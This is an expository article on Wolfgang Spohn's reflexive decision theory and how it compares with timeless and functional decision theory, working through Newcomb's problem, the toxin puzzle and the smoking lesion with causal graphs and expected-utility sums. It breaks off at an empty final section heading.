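# Wolfgang Spohn's reflexive decision theory compared with timeless and functional decision theory

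## Newcomb's problem and how causal decision theory handles it

Reflexive decision theory, developed by the German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, extends causal decision theory (CDT), according to which an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. Its best-known application is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone else has already predicted. Followers of CDT usually answer that she should take both of the boxes on offer. Spohn argues that by CDT's own standards she should take only one, because her decision can cause the prediction as well as the act. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), also lead to taking one box, because they treat the act and the prediction as depending on the output of the same function.

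All these theories use the rule of maximizing expected utility. An agent lists the possible outcomes of an act, multiplies the value of each by the probability that it will occur if she does the act, and adds up the products. She then picks the act with the highest total. The theories differ on what "if she does the act" means.

### The boxes and the two sums

The philosopher Robert Nozick first published the problem in 1969. In the version used in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), an agent stands before a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already forecast her choice and left. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and otherwise put nothing in it. Dollars stand for utility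 throughout.

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work of 1965, reads the "if" as an ordinary conditional probability. The agent asks how likely a full box is given that she one-boxes, and how likely it is given that she two-boxes. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time about either act, the answers are 0.99 and 0.01:

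- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Yudkowsky and Soares mistakenly give the expected value of one-boxing under EDT as $999,000, though they give the correct figure of $990,000 in the same calculation for their own theory. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

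Causal decision theorists calculate the expected payoffs differently. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box, so they use the same probability *p* that the box is full for both choices. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. The table gives the same result without probabilities. Two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing, in decision theorists' terms, because it pays $1,000 more in each column.

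The argument for two-boxing does not depend on the prediction coming first. Spohn (2012) points out in *Reversing 30 years of discussion* that the two-boxer needs only the premise that the act has no causal influence on the prediction, and that the order of events merely makes this premise vivid. Causal decision theorists accept the predictor's 99% accuracy as a fact but deny that it belongs in the expected utility calculation. However, a predictor can follow the argument for two-boxing as easily as the agent can, so an agent known to accept it should expect to find the opaque box empty and receive only $1,000.

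### Causal graphs and intervention

Causal graphs show most clearly why a causal decision theorist can leave a 99% correlation between action and prediction out of the calculation. In these diagrams, each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to their effects. Spohn draws the standard reading of Newcomb's problem with one node each for the action (one- or two-boxing), the prediction and the money. Arrows run from the action and the prediction to the money, but no arrow joins the action and the prediction.

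An onlooker who wanted to explain the predictor's success would have to draw more than this. Yudkowsky and Soares add a node for the agent's predisposition, with one arrow to the act and another leading to the prediction. On this picture the two agree so often because they have a common source. Write *s* for the predisposition, *a* for the act, *f* for the forecast and *m* for the money. The probability of a whole course of events is then a product with one factor for each variable, giving its probability in the light of its direct causes:

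p(s, a, f, m) = p(s) · p(a | s) · p(f | s) · p(m | a, f)

The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how to get from the onlooker's graph to one that an agent can use. The agent does not wait to see what her act will turn out to be; she sets it. To represent this, Pearl cuts every arrow that leads into the action node and strikes the matching factor from the product. This operation is an intervention. For an act *a* that the agent sets by hand, what remains is:

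p_a(s, f, m) = p(s) · p(f | s) · p(m | a, f)

The act now appears only in the last factor, where it helps determine the payout, and no longer in anything that bears on the forecast.

Suppose the agent thinks it an even chance that she has a one-boxing predisposition, and that people always act as they are predisposed. If she *learned* that she had one-boxed, she would become certain of the predisposition, and her probability for a full box would rise from 0.5 to 0.99. If she *sets* her act to one-boxing, she removes the arrow from the predisposition to the act and learns nothing about the predisposition. Her probability for a full box stays at 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, as it does if she sets her act to two-boxing. The expected payoff is therefore $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing.

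### Why not follow every correlation?

Cutting the link between the choice and the prediction can look perverse in Newcomb's problem, because it ignores the predictor's known accuracy. The same kind of cut looks much more reasonable in a medical case that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get the cancer. The agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. She values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding the cancer at $1,000,000.

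If smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, EDT assigns the same expected values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so the EDT agent refrains. But refraining doesn't change whether she has the lesion. She has given up a pleasure to avoid bad news, which the philosopher David Lewis called managing the news. A CDT agent cuts the arrow from the lesion to the act, finds that her risk of cancer is the same either way, and smokes. Spohn, whose version has a gene that causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, agrees that abstaining would be useless.

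Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence, which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s. A person with the lesion can feel her own craving. Once she notices it, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so she may as well smoke, even according to EDT. Yudkowsky and Soares largely concede the point. They argue that the case works only for an agent who is ignorant of her own desires, and that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation could not arise. They recommend that philosophers drop the case, and they offer others.

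In one simple example, an agent may take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise do, in which case she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is all but certain that she will take the $1. Then, given that she takes the $100, a cosmic ray has very probably struck her, leaving her $900 worse off. Under EDT she therefore takes the $1, as she predicted.

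The smoking case matters to the wider dispute because its verdict seems tied to the verdict in Newcomb's problem. Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain, since in both cases something her act cannot affect settles the main outcome. Spohn, Yudkowsky and Soares all want the agent to one-box and smoke, which this argument rules out. Each must therefore explain why the correlation with a predictor should count in calculating expected utility when the correlation with a lesion should not.

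### No probabilities for acts

The agent in the cosmic-ray case goes wrong because her forecast of her own act helps to determine how good the act looks. Long before anyone described that case, Spohn had argued that decision models should not include such forecasts. In *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, Spohn (1977) compared four mathematical models of choice and judged them partly by the principle that a model of a decision must contain no subjective probabilities for the acts among which the agent is choosing. He exempts trivial cases, such as the probability of 1 that an act has given itself. An "act" here is whatever the agent fully controls according to the model. Walking across town is an act if the model ignores possible hindrances, but not if it follows the walk step by step and represents the agent as unsure whether she will get through.

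Spohn gives two arguments. One is that the probabilities an agent assigns to her own acts would play no role in her choice. To choose, she needs to know what she expects from each act and how much she would like the results. She then does the act she likes best, however probable it was, so no one could infer that probability from her choices or preferences.

The other argument is about betting, which ordinarily reveals a person's subjective probabilities when the stakes are small. Someone who thinks rain has one chance in four, for example, will bet on it at any odds better than three to one. But if she is offered a bet on her own next act, she will accept it and do the act if the prize is big enough to make that act her favourite, and decline otherwise. The size of her stake makes no difference, so the odds she accepts don't reveal a degree of belief.

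Spohn considers the objection that people do say how likely they are to do something, as when he himself says he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes this remark to mean that he is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts are the best choice, such as an unusually warm spell or an offer of 1,000 marks for wearing them. Once he is deciding whether to wear shorts, the remark is out of place.

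The betting argument is the weaker of the two because it shows only that bets cannot measure these probabilities. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who examined both arguments in 2002, also thought the argument from idleness was stronger. But that argument proves only that a chooser has no *use* for probabilities of her present acts, not that she has none. Spohn's later theory allows an agent to have beliefs about what she is about to do, but keeps them out of the part of the model that determines her choice.

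A little algebra shows how far the principle reaches. Suppose the agent holds EDT's two conditional probabilities for a full box, 0.99 and 0.01, and also holds a plain, unconditional probability for it. Then her probability of one-boxing follows:

P(one-boxing) = (P(full) − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01)

For instance, if she assigns a probability of 0.304 to the box being full, she is committed to a probability of 0.3 for one-boxing. A model that excludes probabilities for acts must therefore also exclude unconditional probabilities for anything that depends on those acts. So assigning an event an unconditional probability in such a model means treating it as independent of what the agent does. The *p* in the causal decision theorist's sum is a probability of this kind.

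The principle also makes acts uncaused within the model. In the product formula above, each variable with an arrow running into it has a factor for its probability given its causes, which for the act was p(a | s). A model that may not contain probabilities for acts cannot contain this factor, and without the factor there can be no arrow into the act. The agent then has a separate set of probabilities for each act open to her, and the action node has arrows going out but none coming in. Pearl gets the same graph by cutting the arrows into the action node. Since the act has no causes in the model, it shares none with the prediction, and the two are independent.

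This is compatible with human acts having causes. Spohn (2007), in *The Core of Free Will*, distinguishes the standpoint of someone asking what to do from that of an observer asking what will happen. The observer may trace an act to its causes and even hold that they fully determined it. A person who starts to do this with an act she is still deciding on is predicting it rather than deliberating about it.

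### Spohn's change of mind

For a long time Spohn drew the usual conclusion, and by his own account he was an ardent two-boxer from 1976 on. He developed his own version of CDT in his Munich dissertation that year, then reworked it as a book, *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie* (Spohn 1978), with an added section on Newcomb's problem. One-boxers win $990,000 on average and two-boxers $11,000, which prompts the taunt that Lewis made the title of a 1981 paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?" Spohn accepted the standard reply that two-boxers can do nothing about it if irrationality is rewarded.

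This answer has some merit. As Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge, one can always invent a situation that pays people for following a silly rule, such as choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and the payment would not make the rule rational. They reply that Newcomb's predictor pays only for the predicted act, regardless of how the agent reasons. They also describe a test that causal decision theorists find harder to dismiss, which shows that Newcomb's problem differs from the smoking lesion case by CDT's own causal standards. If a CDT agent can commit to one-boxing before the predictor makes the forecast, she will do so, because committing causes a better chance of the million. She will refuse to commit to never smoking, because that would have no effect on whether she has the lesion.

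Spohn came to see the old answer as self-pitying and "just wrong". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* he writes that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". This is more a change of conviction than an argument, and it left him with a problem, since he still accepted CDT and the reasoning that had led him to take two boxes. He kept both and disputed the causal graph instead, arguing that the decision itself may be a common cause of the act and the prediction.

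Spohn presented a first version of this proposal in April 2003. He defended one-boxing in print that year, in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situation*, and made the argument most fully in his 2012 paper. Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010, and functional decision theory followed in 2017.

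## Spohn's argument: the decision causes both the act and the prediction

The usual causal graph of Newcomb's problem has a node for what the agent does but none for her decision to do it. Spohn thinks two-boxers go wrong by leaving the decision out. He first makes the point with a different puzzle, in which the difference between deciding and acting is obvious.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle in 1983. One evening a scientist offers an agent $10,000 if, by midnight, she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A device called a cerebroscope reads her intention, and that reading determines whether she gets the money, whether or not she later drinks.

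The money far outweighs a few hours of sickness. But by noon the cerebroscope will already have taken its reading, and drinking will only make her ill. She can foresee this the evening before. If she expects not to drink, she can hardly intend to, and the cerebroscope would detect any pretence.

In a graph that contains only acts and outcomes, one arrow runs from drinking to sickness and another from the reading to the reward. No arrow connects drinking with the reward, so refusing to drink is best. Spohn objects that this graph omits the intention, which is what the scientist pays for. He adds a decision node, and each of its possible values is a whole decision situation, made up of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they lead to. The node's place in the graph depends on when the agent decides.

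- If she decides at noon, in front of the glass, an arrow runs from the decision to drinking. The reading came earlier, so the decision has no effect on it.
- If she decides before midnight, arrows run from the decision both to drinking and to the reading.

Suppose she would pay $500 to avoid the sickness, and the cerebroscope is never wrong. If she decides at noon, she has some fixed chance *r* of getting the reward. Drinking is worth *r* × $10,000 − $500 and refusing is worth *r* × $10,000, so she should refuse. If she decides before midnight, deciding to drink brings both the reward and the sickness, for a total of $9,500, while deciding to refuse brings nothing. She should therefore decide to drink, and at noon she empties the glass "without wasting any further thought".

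The scientist asked for an early decision, so Spohn considers the graph with the early decision the right one. He uses "decided" in a strong sense that includes intending to stand by the decision and refusing to reconsider it, so an agent who goes to bed planning to think again at noon hasn't decided yet.

### Two places for the common cause

Ellery Eells, who developed the tickle defence, had already added a decision node to Newcomb's problem in 1982. He relied on Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. He assumed that some unknown factor influences both the prediction and the act. Since an agent's beliefs, desires and intention are the complete cause of what she does, this factor can affect her act only through her decision. In his graph, arrows run from the unknown factor to the prediction and the decision,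 and from the decision to the act.

On this picture she should two-box. Because she knows what decision situation she is in, her act gives her no further information about the unknown factor or the prediction. That is, the decision *screens off* the act from the factor behind it. Her probability for a full box is therefore the same whichever act she considers, so two-boxing is still the better choice.

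Spohn's "shamefully simple suggestion" is that the decision itself is the common cause of the act and the prediction in Newcomb's problem. In the toxin puzzle, the decision likewise causes both the drinking and the cerebroscope's reading. If the agent's decision strongly influences the prediction, she does best to decide to take only one box, and when she stands before the boxes she simply takes it.

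A two-boxer can reply that screening off works against Spohn too. In his graph, as in Eells's, an agent who is certain of her decision learns nothing more about the prediction from her act. Spohn therefore has to explain why she should set this certainty aside when she compares the acts.

### Removing the decision node

In the formal part of Spohn's theory, a reflexive decision model is a causal graph that includes the agent's decision nodes, with probabilities for all the variables and a utility function. Each action node has only one parent, which is a decision node. An agent can't anticipate making a second decision about an act without admitting that she hasn't really made the first. An onlooker, however, may count two decisions about one act when someone firmly promises to marry and, two weeks later, just as firmly resolves not to.

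The model allows a decision to come long before its act, as when people plan a holiday months ahead. It also allows a decision to have effects other than the act. Spohn points out that people constantly read each other's intentions from faces and gestures, and says his entire argument "stands and falls with this possibility".

The agent also knows her present decision situation and gives it probability 1. This raises a difficulty, because the whole model is meant to represent that situation, which also appears inside the model as one value of one node. Spohn's solution is that two models can represent the same situation. The one inside is an ordinary decision model, which he derives from the larger model by *truncated reduction*:

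1. Remove the present decision node.
2. Draw arrows from whatever caused the decision to everything the decision caused, and from the act to the decision's other effects.
3. Cut all the arrows that lead into the act, as in an intervention.

In Newcomb's problem this leaves an arrow from the act to the prediction, although the prediction came first. Spohn calls it a "shadow arrow". It represents a correlation due to a common cause that the graph leaves out, not an influence of the act on the past. Similarly, a graph of barometer readings and storms that omits air pressure needs an arrow from the barometer to the storm.

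The agent can rely on the shadow arrow because her decision is the only cause of her act, so she can't bypass it. By contrast, someone who moves a barometer's needle by hand bypasses the air pressure, and so can't bring on a storm. If somebody seized the agent's arm and made her take both boxes, she would learn nothing about the prediction from this, but it wouldn't be her act.

Spohn has to justify drawing the arrow from the act to the prediction. When he removes a common cause from an ordinary causal graph, he draws the new arrow from the earlier effect to the later one. In Newcomb's problem, this rule would make the arrow run from the prediction to the act, and step 3 would cut it. If the predictor detected the decision only after the act, the arrow would run from the act to the prediction, and step 3 would leave it in place. The causal structure is the same in both cases, so Spohn sees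 no reason to treat them differently and always starts the arrow at the act.

A two-boxer need not accept this result, because it depends on removing the decision node *before* cutting the arrows into the act. If the arrow from the decision to the act is cut first, nothing links the act to the prediction once the decision node is removed, and two-boxing is the better choice. The argument about timing doesn't settle which order is right, because a two-boxer who cuts first will also ignore the decision's later side effects. Spohn has better support in the condition that the decision is the act's only parent. Cutting that arrow first means imagining the act occurring without the decision, which isn't one of the agent's options.

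The figures for Newcomb's problem follow directly. Write *d* for the decision, *a* for the act, *f* for the forecast and *m* for the money. The full model is:

p(d, a, f, m) = p(d) · p(a | d) · p(f | d) · p(m | a, f)

Suppose that the agent always carries out her decision and that the predictor detects either decision with 99% accuracy. The act can then stand in for the decision, and the reduced model is:

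p_a(f, m) = p(f | a) · p(m | a, f)

The probability of a full box is 0.99 if she one-boxes and 0.01 if she two-boxes, so the expected values are $990,000 and $11,000, as in EDT. One-boxing would still be better if the decision had a much weaker effect. With these prizes, deciding on one box rather than two only needs to raise the probability of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points.

The reduced model contains no probability for the act and no longer contains the agent's certainty about her decision, which lets Spohn answer the screening-off objection. The agent becomes certain that she will one-box because she has found one-boxing to be best, so she can't use that certainty to work out which act is best. In a talk, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Spohn calls such a prediction of one's own act "epiphenomenal", since it follows from the decision and adds nothing to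 it.

### Is it still causal decision theory?

Truncated reduction also separates Newcomb's problem from the smoking case, which Gibbard and Harper had thought impossible. In Spohn's version of the smoking case, removing the decision node leaves an arrow from the harmful gene to smoking, and step 3 cuts that arrow. Because the decision had no effect on cancer, no arrow runs from smoking to cancer, and the agent may as well smoke.

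Spohn then changes the story so that the desire to smoke causes cancer by a route that doesn't involve smoking. He says that in this version a rational person won't smoke and won't even want to. The table gives the result of the procedure in each case.

| Case | Effects of the decision | Arrow added from the act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxin, decision at noon | Drinking | None | Refuse |
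| Toxin, decision before midnight | Drinking and the reading | To the reading | Drink |
| Newcomb, Eells's graph | The act | None | Two boxes |
| Newcomb, Spohn's graph | The act and the prediction | To the prediction | One box |
| Smoking, harmful gene | Smoking | None | Smoke |
| Smoking, harmful desire | Smoking and cancer | To cancer | Abstain |

The harmful desire is a less convincing example than the toxin. If "desire" means a craving that the agent has before she deliberates, the harm is done whatever she decides, and she might as well smoke. The example works only if the harmful desire is her settled resolve to smoke. Spohn himself says in the talk that we don't choose desires as we choose meals from a menu.

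Spohn gives several reasons for calling his theory a form of CDT. All the arrows in the reflexive model are ordinary causal arrows. A correlation between an act and something the act doesn't cause counts only if the decision is their common cause, so he still advises the person with the gene to smoke. The reduced model follows his principle that a decision model contains no probabilities for acts. He adds that two-boxing can't define CDT, since Eells, whom people class as an evidential decision theorist, also recommended it.

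Spohn's theory can fairly be called CDT if CDT means considering only what one's decision causes. But Gibbard, Harper and Lewis asked what would happen if the agent performed the *act*, and taking the second box does not empty the first. A causal decision theorist of their kind can accept every arrow in Spohn's reflexive graph and conclude that the agent has a reason to be decided on one box, but no reason to take only one. Simon Burgess draws this conclusion from both Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*.

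### Having been decided all along

In the toxin puzzle, the agent hears about the offer before midnight, so she has time to decide before then. In Newcomb's problem, she may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has gone. Her decision then seems to come too late to influence the prediction, and Spohn's graph seems wrong.

Spohn replies that she may start to deliberate at that point without making the decision then. Perhaps she was committed to one-boxing all along by being rational, and the predictor observed her consistent rationality. In that case, she discovers the commitment when she deliberates. Spohn compares this to the belief that there are no polar bears in Africa, which people hold without ever having considered the question. He admits that the idea of an unreflective decision "sounds strange" and calls it the only weak part of his account.

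It is a serious weakness. Someone who would immediately deny that there are polar bears in Africa arguably already believes there are none, but it isn't obvious that someone who would decide on one box after hearing about the game has already decided on it. If she had only a general rationality at the time of the prediction, and it later led to her decision, that rationality is the unknown common cause in Eells's graph, and she should two-box. The argument may also be circular. Being rational commits her to one box only if her decision influences the prediction, and Spohn appeals to that commitment to show that it does.

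However, even a small chance that the agent was decided before the prediction would be enough to favor one-boxing. If she gives this probability *c*, and thinks that otherwise her decision has no effect on the prediction, one-boxing is worth *c* × $980,000 − $1,000 more than two-boxing, so it is better if *c* is above about 0.1%. Spohn doesn't make this calculation, and it won't persuade a two-boxer who holds that an unreflective disposition is never a decision.

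In *Decision and Intervention*, Stern (2019) considers a related uncertainty, whether an agent should regard her choice as an intervention at all. Stern argues that the agent should one-box if the predictor is so reliable that no choice could break the link between her earlier state and her act. This reason for one-boxing doesn't require the agent to have decided early. Stern cites Spohn only as an exception to the rule that causal decision theorists two-box.

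Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, agree with Spohn that the agent should one-box because of a common cause, but find it artificial to place the whole decision before the prediction. In their version, the predictor interviews the player first, and the decision is a process that runs from the interview to the final choice. They propose, as a "friendly amendment", that the first stage of this process is the common cause.

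They model this on a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has left the club, yet golfers who neglect it hit bad shots, because the parts of a swing aren't independent. In their example, a golfer with a sore shoulder reasons that, once the ball is in flight, stopping the swing can only spare her pain. She acts on this dominance argument and hits one bad shot after another.

The amendment makes the early cause less mysterious, but it also weakens the link between that cause and the act. Viger and colleagues allow that the player may change her mind several times after the interview. The first stage then looks like Eells's unknown factor, which the agent's knowledge of her final decision would screen off. They answer that a rational decision process is a unit with no such break. The golfer example doesn't quite support this, because her *plan* to stop her swing spoils the shot,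 and she has that plan before she hits the ball. If a shout startled her into stopping just after impact, the ball would fly as well as ever. The comparison therefore supports Spohn's original claim, that an intention formed early is the cause, better than it supports the amendment.

### Can the agent change her mind?

Even an agent who decided early seems free to reconsider and pour the toxin away at noon, with the $10,000 secure. Spohn replies that if she still regards the matter as open, she never decided, and an accurate cerebroscope or predictor would have detected this. Viger and colleagues similarly argue that the predictor can foresee a player convincing herself that she will one-box, inferring that the million must be there, and then taking both boxes.

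These replies show that an agent gains nothing by *planning* to switch. They don't show why she shouldn't switch if she really was decided but unexpectedly finds herself reconsidering. She is then making a new decision after the reading, and by Spohn's own graph for a late decision, she should refuse the toxin. His definition of being decided excludes reconsideration, but it doesn't give her a reason to avoid reconsidering at noon.

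Edward McClennen addresses this problem with his theory of *resolute choice*, according to which a rational agent can adopt a plan and carry it out even when a fresh calculation would favour abandoning it. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn acknowledges a large debt to this theory and tries to subsume it under his own.

### The 2025 decision rule

Spohn models Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle with one decision node and one action node each. In 2012 he had no general rule for models with several decision nodes: "I don't know, and I think nobody knows." Economists often use *sophisticated choice*, in which an agent predicts what she will want later and, among the plans she will actually carry out, picks the one she presently prefers. In the toxin puzzle, a sophisticated chooser predicts that she won't drink at noon, so she rules out the plan that would earn the reward.

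Spohn thinks that people who expect their preferences to change need to evaluate the change as well as predict it. Someone who foresees an addiction can judge it good and cultivate a taste for fine wine, or judge it bad and fight the habit. *Why the Received Models of Considering Preference Change Must Fail* gives two examples of foreseen changes in preference, each with two interpretations. The economists' models represent both interpretations of an example in the same way, although different strategies seem reasonable under each.

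Spohn (2025), in *Reflective choice*, proposes a rule to fill this gap. A strategy in the new sense specifies what to do in each decision situation the agent may face, including those that result from changes in her beliefs or preferences. In choosing a strategy, the rule takes into account her second-order assessment of how favourable these changes would be. In an earlier paper, *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn applied a ranking of future decision situations to iterated Newcomb's problem, in which the agent plays repeatedly.

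The new rule doesn't alter his verdict on the single game, because his model of that game contains no later decision situations to assess. He had also said in 2012 that the lack of a general rule made no difference to either puzzle. The rule might help with the toxin puzzle if the model had a second decision node for reconsidering at noon. An agent who judged that her frame of mind had changed for the worse by noon would have some reason to stand by her earlier decision. But Spohn says in his talk that he doesn't know whether such assessments can be rational or irrational, so the rule wouldn't show that she ought to drink. The rule also doesn't make it more plausible that someone who had never heard of the boxes had already decided to take one.

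## Timeless and functional decision theory: dependence on the output of a function

Spohn's account has difficulty with cases in which an agent hears about the boxes only after the predictor has gone. Yudkowsky's theories avoid this difficulty because they treat the output of a mathematical function, which doesn't occur at any particular time, as the common source of the act and the prediction.

### Calculators and copies

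*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) begins with uncertainty about arithmetic. Two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, are about to compute 678 × 987 at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines but hasn't done the multiplication. She knows that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of one half.

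If the two displays were independent given everything she knows about the machines, there would be one chance in four that Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune 669,168. But she wouldn't pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if this happens. The calculators' origin in the same factory can't account for the remaining correlation, because she already knows everything about how they work. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the result of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both displays. The node represents her uncertainty about what follows from what she already knows, and he doesn't claim that numbers physically act on the machines. An observer who could see every logical consequence of her beliefs wouldn't need the node.

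Yudkowsky then treats a decision in the same way. He imagines Andy, a person who runs as a computer program. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m., lets the copy choose between the boxes, and fills the opaque box accordingly. Andy himself chooses at 8 a.m. Someone who knew Andy's exact state at 7 a.m., but hadn't worked out what he would do, would still expect him and the copy to choose alike. The graph therefore needs a node for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices. An agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT) considers how good the world would be for each possible output of its decision computation, and produces the output for which the world would be best.

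Real predictors would rarely run exact copies of Andy. Yudkowsky argues that they don't need to, because a simplified model of Andy can leave out details that don't affect his choice, such as the colour of the walls. For a predictor who is wrong once in a thousand games, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from Andy's computation to the prediction and gives it a probability, which he admits is "somewhat ad-hoc".

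### The rule of functional decision theory

The 2010 paper states TDT's procedure only in words. Yudkowsky and Soares give functional decision theory (FDT) a formula. An agent has a probability distribution *P*, a graph *G* and observations *x*, and *V* stands for the utility she receives. She should choose the act *a* that maximizes

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here "do" stands for an intervention, and FDT(P, G, x) is the function node, whose value is the rule's output for these inputs. The node's name refers to the model that contains it, but this circularity is harmless because the agent can represent the output without yet knowing it.

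In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the function node to the act and to the prediction. Write *n* for the output and keep the other letters as before. An intervention on the node leaves:

p_n(a, f, m) = p(a | n) · p(f | n) · p(m | a, f)

If the agent sets the output to one-boxing, she will take one box and the opaque box has a 99% chance of being full. If she sets it to two-boxing, the chance is 1%. The expected values are $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

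An agent who follows this reasoning can be almost certain that she will one-box and that the million is there. To evaluate taking both boxes, she still has to suppose that her function outputs two-boxing, and on that supposition the million is probably not there. So her near-certainty about the million doesn't mean that she should take both boxes.

FDT also treats observations differently from CDT. A CDT agent adds what she sees to her beliefs and then compares acts. An FDT agent uses what she sees to determine which node to set, since her function has a separate output for each possible observation. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, had already described a decision algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and chooses an output. In 2010, Yudkowsky described TDT's procedure only in terms of the computation's output, without specifying whether the agent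 should first update her beliefs on what she sees. Whether she updates makes no difference when the box is opaque, but it determines her choice when she can see inside.

### Did Spohn get there first?

In *Eliezer's Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, posted on Less Wrong, the online forum where Yudkowsky had published many of his ideas, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) argued that Spohn had already discovered TDT's algorithm as a variant of CDT, and that Yudkowsky probably hadn't known of this work. The dates are consistent with this, since Spohn presented his proposal in 2003. Yudkowsky's 2010 reference list doesn't include Spohn. It does include Marion Ledwig's dissertation on Newcomb's problem from the University of Constance, where Spohn taught, but she completed it in 2000, before Spohn proposed one-boxing.

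Later papers briefly credit Spohn. Yudkowsky and Soares list his 2012 paper once, with works by five other authors, among "ideas reminiscent of FDT". *Cheating Death in Damascus*, another paper that defends FDT, names Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier as having proposed related ideas. Neither paper explains how Spohn's theory works.

Muehlhauser lists three parallels between the theories:

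- Both add nodes to Pearl's causal graphs to represent the agent's decision process.
- Both intervene at these nodes, which cuts or screens off whatever lies upstream.
- Both maximize expected utility over the possible values of the nodes.

The first is correct. In Newcomb's problem the graphs have the same shape, with arrows from the added node to the act and the prediction, and from these to the money. The other two don't fit Spohn's 2012 theory. He removes the decision node by truncated reduction and then compares acts, without ever intervening on that node. The sums agree only because the agent always carries out her decision.

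| | Spohn's decision node | FDT's function node |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Whole decision situations | Possible outputs, such as one-boxing |
| Time | Before anything it causes | None |
| Causes | Whatever shapes the agent's beliefs and desires | None, though causes determine which function she carries out |
| Link to the prediction | Must be causal | May be causal or logical |
| Role in the choice | Spohn removes it before comparing acts | The agent sets it to each output in turn |

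A commenter on Muehlhauser's post pointed out the most important difference, that Spohn had no concept of decision-making as an algorithm or of a logical correlation between copies of one. Muehlhauser acknowledged "major differences" in motivation and later development. Before TDT, Spohn defended one-boxing with a graph in which the agent's decision is a common cause, but he didn't discover TDT's algorithm.

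Yudkowsky and Soares also cite Spohn's 1977 paper in their case against EDT, crediting it with the point that extreme prior probabilities can make an EDT agent do anything. If the agent is certain that she will take $1 rather than $100, she can't calculate an expected value conditional on taking the $100, so she takes the $1. Wolfgang Schwarz disputes this in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He points out that many philosophers think one can conditionalize on an event of probability zero, and that even if the value of taking $100 were undefined, it wouldn't follow that taking $1 is better.

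Spohn objected in 1977 that probabilities for one's own acts play no role in deciding what to do. FDT allows an agent to have such probabilities, and she may be nearly certain that her function outputs one-boxing. But the intervention overrides this probability when she compares her options, so it plays no role in her decision, as Spohn thought.

### Dependence without a causal path

Yudkowsky and Soares use the term *subjunctive dependence* for the relation between a function and the systems that compute it. In one of their examples, two working calculators on opposite sides of the universe both add 6288 and 1048. If one shows 7336, the other almost certainly does too. Humans built one, but aliens who discovered arithmetic independently may have built the other, so the two needn't share any relevant causal history.

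Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, her note depends causally on the calculator and subjunctively on the sum. Correlation alone is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would not have been green if the Paris one had been.

This separates FDT from Spohn's theory in a variant of Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent somehow knows that a machine on the far side of the universe, with no causal connection to her, carries out the same decision function as she does, and that her opaque box contains a million only if the machine outputs one-boxing. An FDT agent takes one box. On Spohn's theory she should take both, because his graph has no path from her decision to the machine, so truncated reduction adds no arrow from her act to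 the money. She should still take both if some event in the distant past had shaped both her and the machine, since that event would have the same role as the unknown factor in Eells's graph, which also favours two-boxing.

Spohn could hardly add a function node to his graphs without changing his theory. Standard probability theory assigns every mathematical truth probability 1, so it cannot represent uncertainty about what a known function will output. He also would not want the link such a node would add, because he intends his theory to remain a form of CDT.

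### Supposing the impossible

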